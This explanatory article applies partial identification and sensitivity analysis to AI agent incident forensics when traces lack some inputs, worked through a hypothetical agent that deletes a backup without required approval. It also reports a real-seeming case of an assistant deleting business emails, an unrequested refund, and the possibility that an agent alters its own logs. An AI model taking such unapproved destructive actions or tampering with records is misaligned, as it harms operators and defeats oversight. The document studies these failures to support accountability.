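# Bounding how much unlogged inputs could explain an AI agent's decisions

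## What is asked when part of an agent's input was not recorded

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies use agents to fix code, answer customers and maintain servers. When an agent causes damage, investigators usually start from a stored record of the run, and their explanation determines whether blame falls on the agent and its developer, the operator who configured it, or whoever supplied a document it used. These records often have gaps. For example, a page that entered the model's input moments before the action may be missing from the record, and one sentence on that page could overturn the explanation.

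Two families of statistical methods deal with this kind of missing information. Partial identification finds the range of answers compatible with the data when the data do not determine a single answer. Sensitivity analysis measures how a conclusion changes as the assumed influence of an unseen factor grows. Both come from fields where researchers often cannot run the experiment they want. Researchers studying an agent often can, which changes how the methods work.

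### Agents, contexts and traces

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a language model and a scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model. At each step the model receives text and produces more text, which often includes a tool call, a request that the scaffold run a search, execute a command, edit a file or query another service. The scaffold feeds the result back to the model as new text, and the process repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit. Runs range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps.

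The context is all the text and data the model receives when it chooses an action. It includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. Many agents also keep a memory, a store of notes from earlier work. Many use retrieval, in which a search component picks documents from a collection and the scaffold pastes them into the context. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieval as a way to extend a model beyond its fixed knowledge from training.

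*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's action as a random draw from a probability distribution that depends on the whole interaction history. The same context can therefore lead to different actions on different runs, so it is natural to measure an action rate, the share of repeated runs from the same context in which the agent takes a given action. Changing one document can shift that rate without any change to the model. In one scenario that Qian and colleagues constructed, a customer asks only about a late shipment, and the agent issues a refund. A stored memory that earlier refunds had earned good feedback tipped the decision.

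Even the label on a text can affect how a model responds to it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims from models' own reasoning and presented them, byte for byte identical, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models' rate of explicitly correcting the errors rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

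A trace is the step-by-step record of one agent run. Software hooks around the agent write it, and the developers decide what the hooks capture. A trace can therefore include the time, duration and document number of a retrieval but not the document's text. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that a detailed log may still provide too little evidence. By their criteria, identifiers and timestamps without the content do not count as a record of an operation's input. Reconstructing the missing input from other sources can also fail because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, the pieces of a context come from several places, including the scaffold and the model's provider.

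An unlogged input is anything that was in the agent's context but is not in the trace. Such gaps already hamper real investigations. *LMLineage* (2026) describes a publicly reported incident in which an assistant with mailbox access deleted business emails. Compaction, the automatic shortening of a long context, had removed the instruction not to delete, and afterwards nobody had an objective way to tell what was lost. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that, in controlled tests, failures were located less accurately when the inputs to each model call were missing.

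### The deleted backup

In a hypothetical example, a maintenance agent looks after a company's servers. Its rules require approval before it deletes a backup volume. It deletes one, and the trace contains no approval. The trace shows that shortly before the deletion, the agent fetched one page of the runbook, the company's collection of operating procedures, but the text of that page is missing.

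The investigators still have the model and the rest of the context, so they can re-run the model from a recorded step with chosen text in place of the missing input. With neutral filler as a baseline, the agent deletes the volume in 24 of 200 runs, or 12%. This rises to 35% with a page describing the volume as out of date and no longer in use, and to 90% with a page containing an approval for the deletion.

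Who seems to be at fault depends on what the page contained. If the page was harmless, the agent broke its rule without encouragement, as it does about one time in eight, and the fault looks like the developer's. If the page contained an approval, the agent mostly acted on text that resembled permission, and attention shifts to whoever wrote the page and to the operator who let the agent take approvals from a runbook. If the page described the volume as stale, fault is harder to judge, because that description nearly triples the action rate but the agent still leaves the volume alone in about two thirds of runs.

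With 24 deletions in 200 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the baseline runs from about 8% to 17%. A few thousand more runs would make that interval very narrow, but they would not reduce the gap between 12% and 90%, which exists because the page's contents are unknown.

### Counterfactuals and hidden common causes

Blaming the missing page means claiming that the outcome would have been different if that page had been different and everything else had stayed the same. A trace cannot establish this because it records only what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise this objection to the common practice of having a person or a language model read a finished transcript and name the cause. They argue that a reader cannot distinguish something that caused the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They call for an experiment that freezes the run at a step, changes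 only the history the agent receives, and lets the run continue.

Unlogged inputs make it harder to tell what caused an agent's decision, because any of them may be a hidden common cause (or unobserved confounder), an unrecorded factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect. Suppose a trace contains a planning note in which an agent lists a volume for removal, followed by the removal. An unlogged page could have led to both the note and the removal, even though the note looks like the cause. In that case, deleting the note from the context might have little effect on the removal.

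The classic dispute over a hidden common cause was about cigarettes. In the 1950s, several studies found far more lung cancer among smokers than among non-smokers, and the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that an unknown gene might both incline people to smoke and give them cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 with what *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) calls the first sensitivity analysis. They granted that such a gene might exist and asked how strong it would have to be to explain smokers' risk, which was about nine times that of non-smokers. Even if only carriers ever developed the disease, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and more than that if any non-carriers developed it. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, adds that the risk ratio for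 heavy smokers was about 60 and that nobody could name a plausible candidate. Geneticists later found a variant that affects both smoking and lung cancer, but at a given level of smoking, two copies of it multiply the odds of the disease by only about 1.7, far too little to explain the association. The other tradition began in economics with Charles Manski, who, from *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990) onward, derived the range of treatment effects consistent with the data and a few defensible assumptions, while other economists added stronger assumptions to reach a single number.

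*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a few totals are enough to bound an unknown share. Out of 100 patients, 90 would die without treatment, but nobody knows which patients those 90 are. Doctors treat 50 of the 100. At most 10 of the treated patients would have survived anyway, so at least 40 of them come from the group of 90. The share of that group who received treatment therefore lies between 40/90 and 50/90, or 44% to 56%. This range requires no assumption about how the doctors chose whom to treat. A sensitivity analysis would add one, such as a limit on how strongly an unrecorded symptom influenced the doctors, and then show how the range changes as that limit is loosened.

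In the backup case, partial identification means working out which texts the missing page could have held given everything else that is known (the admissible contents), and finding the lowest and highest answers across them. Sensitivity analysis means starting from the finding against the agent and working out how far the page would have to move the action rate from its 12% baseline before that finding fails.

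### What changes when the subject can be re-run

Byun and colleagues note that once a patient has received treatment, nobody can say what would have happened without it. An epidemiologist who worries about a hidden factor therefore knows neither who has the factor nor what it does to them. Cornfield and colleagues, for example, had to reason about a gene that nobody had found and whose effect nobody could measure.

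The investigators of the deleted backup are better placed because they can test the agent's response directly. They inserted an approval and counted how often the agent deleted the backup, so they are mainly uncertain about what the missing page said, and much less about how the agent would respond to it. They are worse placed in another respect because the page could have held any text, whereas Fisher's gene was either present or absent. Most of the work is therefore narrowing down what the page could have said and choosing which possibilities to test.

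Researchers already run experiments of this form on complete records. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of ten documents from a search agent's results, replays the agent from that step with the earlier steps unchanged, and attributes every later difference to the deleted document. That inference is safe only if the agent would have behaved the same way again with the document left in. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead runs each altered version many times and compares the distributions of outcomes. It also resamples the same decision with nothing changed, a null intervention that measures how much the outcome varies by chance.

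Re-running the agent has limits that more runs cannot remove. It needs the same model, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp caution that exact replay may be impossible for models hosted by a provider. In that case, investigators have to show that re-runs match the original system on average, within a margin fixed beforehand. Re-runs also show only how often the agent takes an action, and cannot recover the single run that did the damage. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, concludes that because model decisions vary, even a complete reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation. In the backup case, the agent deletes the volume in 12% of runs when filler replaces the page, so the original run could have ended in deletion whatever the page contained.

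### Whether anyone has joined the two fields

Eight searches of the preprint server arXiv for papers from mid-2025 onward found none that use sensitivity analysis to explain an agent's past action from an incomplete trace. The searches could have missed older papers and those published only in journals.

The nearest match, *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), addresses whether an organisation should approve a future change to an agent, such as a stricter safety gate, based on its existing logs. Where the new rule would have departed from the logged run, the paper follows Manski and computes every harm rate consistent with the logs. For a gate that refuses risky actions and lets the agent try again, the possible rates ran from 24.4% to 34.5%. The approval limit was 25%, so the logs were not enough to decide whether to approve the gate. Re-running only the blocked episodes from saved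 states gave an estimate of 27.9%, compared with 28.8% in live runs. The paper also works out how far restored runs may drift from live behaviour before the test becomes worthless. These methods are useful for explaining past actions, and the agreement with live runs is good evidence that re-running can stand in for the real system, at least in a sandbox. But the paper estimates what an agent would do under a rule that has never been in force, whereas the unknown in the backup case is a text that once existed.

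Retrospective work tends to stop after showing that the record is insufficient. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, built pairs of failed runs with identical visible traces but different true origins, to test whether language models decline to name an origin. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) assigns the verdict "undecidable" when the surviving records cannot settle a claim. Both are right to refuse a false answer, but refusal alone does not distinguish a gap that could reverse the finding from one that could barely change it. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) compares several overlapping logs to produce intervals, but for the number of missing actions rather than the content of a missing input. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also derives causal bounds, but on what an AI system will choose in unfamiliar settings.

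*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) comes closest to the legal side of the problem. It defines several versions of the causal effect of one step in a run and specifies what a provider must record for anyone to estimate them, but does not bound the effect when the record is incomplete. Mahale also points to a gap in the EU's AI Act. The right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, but the logging duties that could supply the evidence for one do not apply until 2 December 2027.

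## Finding out what the record lacks

Investigators must notice that an input is missing before they can assess how much it might change a finding. Traces rarely list what they omit, so investigators have to work out what the model must have received and check each part against the trace. They also need to know why each missing part is absent, because the reason determines whether the surviving records are representative of the lost ones.

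### Listing the gaps

This procedure is derived from the definition of a context and is not an established standard. The investigator starts with the model call that produced the action in question and reads the scaffold's code and configuration to see which pieces of text it assembles for such a call. For each piece, the trace may hold the full text, part of it, only a reference such as a document number, or nothing. If the full text is missing, the investigator notes when the piece entered the context, who could have written it and where a copy might survive. The investigator then repeats the check for earlier calls, because a page missing from the trace at step 3 may have shaped a note that the trace records in full at step 9.

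| Item | How it goes missing | Where a copy may survive |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions and tool descriptions | Logging software omits them as sensitive or bulky | Code repository, deployment history |
| Retrieved text | The trace holds only a document number | The document store, if it keeps old versions |
| Tool outputs | Logging software stores only the beginning | Logs of the service that the tool called |
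| Memory files | The agent or a user later overwrites them | Backups, file history |
| Compacted history | A summary replaces the older messages | Records of earlier calls |
| Results of provider-side tools | The provider runs a search on its own servers, and the scaffold never handles the text | The provider |
| Hidden reasoning | The provider withholds it or returns a summary | The provider |
| Model version | The trace holds a general name that the provider can later assign to a newer model | The provider's response |

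A document that still exists may have changed since the agent read it. If the runbook software keeps dated versions, the investigators of the deleted backup can look up the version that was live when the agent fetched it, and they don't need statistics to fill the gap. If the software keeps only the current page, someone may have edited that page since, perhaps because of the incident.

Either the scaffold or the logging software can cut text from a tool output. Many scaffolds shorten a long output before passing it to the model. The trace has no gap in that case, because the model never received the missing text. If the logging software shortened the output, the model received text that the investigator cannot see. A stored output that breaks off mid-sentence looks the same in both cases, so the investigator needs the scaffold's code or a token count to tell which happened.

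Hidden reasoning is text that many models generate before their visible answer. In the call that chose the action, the model produced this reasoning after receiving the context, so it is not an unlogged input. Each re-run generates new reasoning, so the action rate already averages over it. Reasoning from earlier calls counts as an input if the scaffold or the provider feeds it back into the context. The model version also belongs on the list, although it is not part of the context, because re-running a different version measures a different agent.

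The record can also lack the rules in force at the time. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a trace can record tool calls without the version of the policy that allowed them. In the backup case, the rule requiring approval might have had an exception that week. Of the 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agent systems that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly showed execution traces, but only 6 clearly showed where a person or a policy could stop the agent. The sample favours detailed documents and covers only public ones, so companies may keep records they do not describe.

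### What logging software keeps

In their November 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues compare 16 approaches to agent logging. These commonly record each operation's inputs, outputs, duration and token count, and which agent or workflow it belonged to. Fewer record the agent's reasoning or the permissions behind an action, which do not appear in ordinary runtime events unless a developer deliberately exposes them. Links between agents are also recorded inconsistently, so a log may show what two agents each did but not how their actions were connected.

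Wang and colleagues warn that later processing cannot faithfully recover evidence that was never logged. Some tools try to fill the gap, such as Watson, a system in the survey that reconstructs an agent's possible reasoning from its visible inputs and outputs. The result may be a useful hypothesis, but an investigator who files it with the trace risks treating a guess as evidence.

The survey describes what logging systems can record, but a deployed agent's records depend on its settings, and many developers never change the defaults. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the default is to record no instructions, inputs or outputs, because they are often large and sensitive. Developers can opt in to recording this content, either in the trace or in separate storage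 with a reference in the trace. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. Even after a developer opts in, the software may shorten individual messages. For a retrieved document, the recommended minimum is an identifier and a relevance score, which is roughly what the investigators have for the runbook page.

The same conventions do preserve some useful facts. They have separate fields for the model the application requested and the model that answered, with the general name gpt-4 and the dated version gpt-4-0613 as example values. They also recommend recording token counts.

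OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a guide from May 2026, confirms that traces by default contain only metadata such as model names, token counts and durations. The project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository the following month. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. They may therefore change, so an investigator should look up the version that the agent's software followed on the day of the run.

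Products also differ in what they record by default. Microsoft's AI library for .NET leaves out sensitive content unless a developer sets an environment variable, as its source file *TelemetryHelpers.cs* shows. NVIDIA's guardrails software has the same default, and the environment variable can turn recording on or off regardless of the configuration file. Axiom, a monitoring company, records full messages by default. A saved configuration file is therefore weak evidence of what an agent's software recorded, unless the investigator also knows how the environment variables were set at the time.

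In the most extreme case, only the agent's final text remains. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can happen when someone copies an answer into a report or an email. The paper proposes building a faint statistical pattern into each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor who holds the keys can later tell which agent wrote which passage. This could show which of several agents wrote a false sentence, but not which document led it to do so.

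### Signs of a missing input

Providers charge by the token, the unit in which models process text (about three quarters of an English word), so records often include token counts even when they lack the text. If a call's input count is higher than the recorded text can account for, some input is missing from the record, and the difference is its length in tokens. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the input count should include tokens that the provider served from its cache, so caching alone should not create a difference.

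Suppose, with invented numbers, that the call in which the maintenance agent requested the runbook page had 6,200 input tokens and 80 output tokens. The next call, which chose the deletion, had 7,030 input tokens. If the scaffold only added text between the two calls, it added 7,030 − 6,200 − 80 = 750 tokens besides the agent's own output. The investigators then send a page of known length through the same scaffold and find that the labels around a tool result take up 10 tokens. That leaves 740 tokens for the missing page, or about 550 words.

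Comparing neighbouring calls is safer than counting the whole recorded context, because tool descriptions and other fixed text cancel out. But the 740-token estimate for the page is too low if some of the 80 output tokens were hidden reasoning that never returned to the context, or if the scaffold removed old messages between the calls.

A length of about 740 tokens rules out an empty page, a short error message and a 20-page manual, but not an approval, which could be one line on a page of any length. If three old versions of the page survive and only one is about that long, it is a strong candidate for what the agent read.

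Other token counts can reveal other gaps. Input counts should keep rising while a scaffold only adds to the context, so a sudden fall suggests compaction. An output count far above the length of the visible answer suggests hidden reasoning. Providers usually cache the beginning of a context and reuse it only while it stays the same. A sharp drop in cached tokens can therefore mean that something near the start changed, such as the system instructions, although the cache may also have expired.

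A second check is to look for gaps in the identifiers. Step numbers may jump from 14 to 16, a tool call may have no matching response, or a step may refer to a parent step that is not in the trace. Unbroken numbering does not prove that a trace is complete, because calls to a tool that the logging software does not capture never receive a number. OpenTelemetry advises developers to add logging by hand for tools that automatic logging does not cover, but some will not have done so.

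An action can also contain facts that appear nowhere in the recorded text. Suppose an agent emails an invoice to an address that doesn't appear in any of its recorded messages, documents or tool results. The address came from an unlogged input, from the model's training, or from the model making it up. If the address is real, private and correct, an unlogged input is by far the most likely source. Searching the trace for every name, number and file path in the action takes little time, and re-running the agent can then test a suspected source.

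### Random and selective gaps

Some gaps are unrelated to what the agent did. A logging server may crash at unpredictable moments, or a company may save storage by keeping a random tenth of its runs. The surviving runs are then a smaller sample of the same behaviour, so analysing them alone makes the answers less precise but does not bias them. Other gaps are selective, meaning the chance of losing a text is related to its content or the agent's behaviour.

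Several common causes of missing text are selective:

- Logging software that cuts long outputs loses more text from long documents than from short ones.
- Redaction removes names and other personal details. An approval usually names the person who gave it, so a privacy filter may remove the very line that an investigator needs.
- OpenTelemetry's field for tool results covers successful calls. For a failed call, the trace may hold only a short code such as "timeout", even if the agent received a long error message and acted on it.
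- Compaction happens in long runs, which are often the ones where the agent ran into difficulty.
- OpenTelemetry describes recording full content in the trace as best suited to settings such as pre-production. Complete traces may therefore come mostly from tests, while the incident happened in live use.
- An agent that can write to its own logs may also have altered them.

An invented example shows how a selective gap distorts an analysis. A company wants to know how many of its agent's rule-breaking deletions were prompted by an approval on a runbook page. It has 100 rule-breaking deletions to study, but its logging software cuts off long pages, so the full page survives in only 70 cases. Of those 70 pages, 7 contain an approval. Of the 30 long pages, 18 contained one before they were cut off, because long pages tend to include a history of past changes with sign-offs. The true share is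 25%, but an analyst who uses only the complete traces gets 10% and concludes that approvals are a minor problem.

If the 30 texts had disappeared at random, about a quarter of the remaining 70 pages would have contained an approval, and the answer would have been close to correct. More data would not help the analyst, because 10,000 deletions logged under the same rule would produce the same 10% with a narrower and more misleading confidence interval.

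Analysts can sometimes correct for selective loss when it depends only on something the trace records. If the software had truncated a random half of the long pages, the analyst could have used the intact ones to estimate what the others had lost. In the example, the software truncated every long page, so the analyst has no intact ones to base an estimate on.

Investigators of a single incident can make the same mistake. If they conclude that the missing page had a 10% chance of containing an approval because 10% of recorded pages contain one, they are assuming that the page went missing for reasons unrelated to its content. They can partly check this assumption by comparing runs with and without gaps on features that every trace records, such as duration, token counts and the actions taken. A clear difference is evidence of selective loss. Similar figures are reassuring but cannot rule it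 out, because the lost texts may differ in ways that don't affect the recorded features.

### How much missing inputs hurt diagnosis

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* measures how much harder it is to diagnose real failures when traces are incomplete. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems working on research questions, web tasks and software repairs. The researchers placed a recording layer between each system and its model to capture every request and response without changing the agents. Three experienced developers then marked the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step, usually the point at which failure became inevitable.

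Language models then tried to find the same step. The strongest method that only read the trace let the model look up individual steps as it went. It found the decisive step in 30% of runs with full traces, 19% without the inputs to each call, and 17% without the inputs and the metadata (which included the task, the agents' standing prompts and the system's design). Finding the responsible component was easier, and accuracy there fell from 66% to 54%.

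Part of this poor performance comes from the model that reads the traces, since it missed the decisive step 70% of the time even when the traces were complete. The effect of incomplete logs is clearer in the researchers' review of 184 failures from an older benchmark, Who&When, which logs only what the agents produced. Developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of these failures from the logs, which left out the instructions given to each agent, the exact history it received and the tool results added to its next prompt. In one case, the researchers restored the inputs by rerunning the original system, and most of the ambiguity disappeared.

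The benchmark covers only three systems, and its main results use GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Zhu and Pu later gave 218 of the runs to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. These models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of runs with the full view, and in none with the content redacted. The results show that newer models need the content too, but they are not comparable with the 30% because Zhu and Pu shortened each request to 3,000 characters.

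The developers' labels are a weaker part of the benchmark. Before discussing their answers, the three had an agreement score of 0.64 on which step was decisive, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also labelled from finished transcripts, a practice Pakhomov and Nijkamp criticise. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model matches experts' considered opinion, which may differ from the true cause.

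### Identical records with different causes

Zhu and Pu avoid uncertain labels by planting the faults. In each run of their benchmark, TelemetrySuffBench, an agent has to update one record, such as an order or a support ticket, and a final check tests whether the right record changed. To create a failure, their software makes one of nine components pass on a valid reference to the wrong record. Nothing looks wrong until a later step follows the reference and the agent changes the wrong record. The faulty runs come in pairs that share a task and a final error but have the fault in different components. There are 108 pairs and 96 runs without faults, for a total of 312 traces.

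Five language models received each run in six versions, from the full trace down to a bare outline of its steps. With the full trace, they detected almost every failure and identified the step where it began in 33.8% to 97.2% of faulty runs, depending on the model. In three of the restricted versions, they still scored at least 99.5% on F1, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms, but no model traced more than 0.5% of the failures to the step where they began. About 98% of the answers named the step at which the wrong record changed, which is where the damage became visible.

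One of those restricted versions follows OpenTelemetry's format, but Zhu and Pu included only a conservative set of general fields. A developer who opts in to recording messages would keep much more. The result therefore applies to traces that contain little beyond metadata, as default traces do, and not to the format in general.

Zhu and Pu also removed seven kinds of information from the full trace, one at a time. Without the content of the agent's decisions (here, the reference it selected), every model's accuracy fell to zero. Removing the documents and lookup tables that gave the references their meaning cut accuracy by 19 to 80 percentage points. Removing tool inputs and changes of state did little harm, and four of the five models did as well or better without them, probably because the fault lay in a reference. In the backup case, however, the missing page is the result of a tool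 call, and its text is the most important thing the investigators lack.

Without the decision content, the two runs in each pair have the same visible record, so a model that guessed between the two possible origins would be right about half the time. The models scored zero rather than about half because 98% of their answers named a later step, where the agent followed the reference.

When two runs have the same record but different causes, any method that uses only the record must either give the same answer for both or choose at random, so it cannot reliably be right about both. In the case of the deleted backup, a harmless page, a page calling the volume out of date and a page with an approval could all have left the same trace, apart from differences in length. Even a better model or a more experienced investigator could not distinguish them using that trace alone, so the investigators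 need either evidence from outside it or a finding that allows for all three.

Zhu and Pu tested whether models recognise when a record does not support a single origin. They took 72 pairs of records, hid enough information to make the two records in each pair identical, and told the models to answer "insufficient evidence" in such cases. No model named a single origin when the remaining record was sparse, but the models did so in 12.5% to 100% of cases when it was rich in other details. A prompt that asked them to eliminate the alternative explanations first helped three of the five models.

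| Model | Named a single cause, basic prompt | Named a single cause, elimination prompt | Abstained needlessly when the cause was identifiable, basic → elimination prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% → 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% → 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |

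The contrast between sparse and rich records is the most useful result for investigators. Models that had abstained on the sparse records gave confident answers on the rich ones, even though the added details did not distinguish between the two causes. A long, detailed trace may give people the same false confidence, although Zhu and Pu did not test people. With the elimination prompt, however, GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in about a third of the cases where the record did identify the cause.

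All the main runs are synthetic and use one family of faults. A second kind of fault gave the same pattern, but that test had only 25 faulty runs and one model. Most results come from a single response to each request. Each faulty run has one planted cause, and the models choose from a list that includes the responsible component and step. In a real incident, several inputs may have contributed, and the one that mattered most may not appear in the trace.

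## Stating the causal question and bounding the answer without assumptions

People who ask why the maintenance agent deleted the backup may want to know different things. Whoever wrote the runbook page wants to know whether the page was necessary, meaning that the deletion would not have happened without it. A team that runs similar agents wants to know whether the page is sufficient, meaning that it would cause a deletion in a run that would otherwise have ended without one. An operator with records of a hundred such deletions wants to know what share of them had a given cause.

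A page can be necessary for most of the deletions that follow it and still be far from sufficient to cause one. The page that describes the volume as out of date raises the deletion rate from 12% to 35%. Most of those deletions would not have happened with harmless text, yet about two thirds of the runs that receive the page do not delete the volume. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) connects necessity with a particular event and sufficiency with the general tendency of one kind of event to produce another. Necessity is therefore mainly what matters when investigating a single incident, while sufficiency matters when deciding whether to take the page down.

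"Without the page" also needs a definite meaning, because something else would have been in its place. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in only 1% of runs when the page forbids deletion (an invented figure). Compared with that page, even neutral filler looks like the main cause of the deletions that follow it, since at least 11 in 12 of them would not have happened if the page had forbidden deletion. Investigators should choose the comparison before they run any tests. In the backup case, the comparison is neutral filler.

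Some tools apply a weaker test than necessity. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run with several alternatives, re-executes everything after it, and gives the step a responsibility score of 1 if at least one alternative turns failure into success. This is a sensible test for finding a repair, but a step can also score 1 by chance. If an agent fails in 90% of runs regardless of what a step contains, and an investigator runs five alternatives once each, the step has a 41% chance of scoring 1.

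### Where the missing input sits in the causal diagram

In a causal diagram, each input and action is a point, and an arrow joins one point to another if the first directly influences the second. *Causal Agent Replay* models an agent's run this way and points out that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step that decided on it. The suspected cause is therefore often an earlier step, such as a planning note in which the agent lists the volume for removal. How strongly to suspect the note depends on where the missing page is in the diagram relative to it.

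The page may be a hidden common cause of both the note and the deletion. Suppose half of an agent's runs receive a harmless page and half receive a page calling the volume out of date. The agent writes the note in 10% of runs with the harmless page and 80% of runs with the other page. It then deletes the volume in 12% of runs with the harmless page and 35% of runs with the other, whether or not it wrote the note. An analyst who can see only the notes and the deletions will find a deletion rate of 32% after a note and 16% without one, even though the note has no effect on deletion.

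Re-running the agent solves this problem because the investigator decides whether the note is in the context, so the page no longer influences whether it is there. But the page must stay the same with and without the note, and its text is missing, so the investigator has to repeat the comparison for each of the page's admissible contents.

If the page arrived after the note and for unrelated reasons, it is a separate cause whose only arrow points to the deletion. Comparing runs with and without the note then gives an unbiased estimate of its average effect. That average can still mislead about a single incident, because a note that makes little difference alongside harmless text might matter a great deal alongside an approval.

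The page may also be a step between the note and the deletion. After listing the volume for removal, the agent might have searched for instructions and found the page. An investigator who tests the note with filler in place of the page excludes this route and may underestimate the note's effect. To measure the note's whole effect, the investigator removes the note and lets the agent fetch whatever it then chooses, which requires a copy of the runbook as it stood that day. To measure the page's own effect, the investigator keeps the note and replaces only the page.

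The order of events rules out some of these roles. A page that entered the context at step 9 cannot have caused a note at step 5, unless the same text had reached the agent earlier by another route, such as its memory. If more than one role remains possible, the cautious course is to analyze each and report the widest range.

### Manski's range for many incidents

The operator's question, about the share of incidents with a given cause, is the easiest to bound. Suppose a company has 100 incidents, of which 70 have full traces. Investigators attribute 28 of these to the agent's own disposition, meaning that the agent would have acted the same way if harmless text had replaced any suspicious input. They attribute the other 42 to something the agent read. The traces for the remaining 30 incidents have gaps that make a judgement impossible.

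Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the possible range from the law of total probability, which splits an overall share into the part that comes from complete records and the part that comes from incomplete ones:

share due to disposition = (share among full traces × 0.70) + (share among incomplete traces × 0.30)

Among the 70 full traces, 28 cases came from the agent's disposition, a share of 0.40. The share among the 30 incomplete traces is unknown. If it is q, the overall share is 0.28 + 0.30q. This ranges from 28%, if none of the incomplete cases came from the agent's disposition, to 58%, if all of them did. The range is 30 percentage points wide, equal to the share of traces that are incomplete, because q can take any value from 0 to 1. Recovering one trace narrows the range by one point, whether or not that case came from the agent's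 disposition.

The calculation requires no assumptions about why the traces are incomplete. Manski calls this kind of gap an identification problem, which persists however large the sample is. A company with 10,000 incidents and the same proportions would still have a range of 28% to 58%.

To get a single number, an analyst must add an assumption. The most common one is that the data are missing at random, meaning that the incomplete cases resemble the complete ones. Here it gives 40%. Manski considers this assumption highly credible only in an ideal randomised experiment, where chance decides which outcomes researchers can see. In the earlier example of the truncated runbook pages, the assumption gave 10% when the true share was 25%. Manski's method would have given a range of 7% to 37%, which is wide but includes the true share.

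Another way to get a single number is to fill the gaps with invented values and analyse the data as if they were complete. Statisticians call this imputation, and *Inference with Imputed Data* (2022) argues that no version of it solves the problem of missing data in general. An investigator does the same thing by asking a language model to guess the contents of a missing page and then treating the guess as the original.

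Critics say that such ranges are often too wide to use. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but later dismissed the resulting error figures as too large to be useful. Manski replies that stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions but make them less credible. In the example, the range rules out the claims that the agent's disposition explains only a tenth of the incidents or as much as three quarters of them. But it includes 50%, so it doesn't show whether disposition explains most of them.

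The 70 judgements based on full traces may also be wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark the steps that led to failure in 289 complete logs, and the experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. Some of that disagreement was about what the agent ought to have done, such as whether it should have searched the web before writing code, so the disagreement rate can't be used directly as an error rate for judgements about causes. If an analyst allows for up to 7 of the 70 judgements being wrong in either direction, the range widens to between 21% and 65%.

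The same reasoning limits how far a hidden common cause can distort a comparison. In the planning-note example, 45% of runs contained the note, and the agent deleted the volume in 32% of those. Nobody observed what the agent would have done with a note in the other 55%, so if every run had contained one, the deletion rate could have been anywhere from about 15% to 70%. The true figure is 23.5%. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung and Kang, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. When a share e of cases has the supposed cause, the probability of any outcome among them differs by at most 1 − e from its probability if every case had that cause. This bound requires no knowledge of the hidden factor, but it is wide when the supposed cause is rare. For an input that appears in 5% of traces, it allows an error of up to 95 percentage points.

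### The probability of necessity

For a single incident, Tian and Pearl define the probability of necessity as the probability that the action would not have happened without the input, given that both in fact occurred. Let p1 be the action rate with the input and p0 the rate without it. If the input is assigned independently of how the agent would respond, the probability of necessity lies between these limits:

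max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) and min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

Counting gives the limits on the share of deletions that needed the out-of-date page. A language model uses random numbers to choose each token, so suppose there are 100 equally likely sets of random numbers it might have drawn. With the page in the context, 35 of these sets lead to a deletion. With filler in its place, 12 do. Nobody knows how many sets are in both groups. If all 12 are among the 35, the other 23 deletions needed the page, so the share is 23/35, or 0.66. If none of them are, all 35 deletions needed the page and the share is 1.

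Deletion follows in 90 draws with the approval and in 12 with filler. Only 10 draws do not end in deletion with the approval, so at least 2 of those 12 end in deletion either way, and at most all 12 do. Between 78 and 88 of the 90 deletions therefore needed the approval, which puts the probability of necessity between 0.87 and 0.98.

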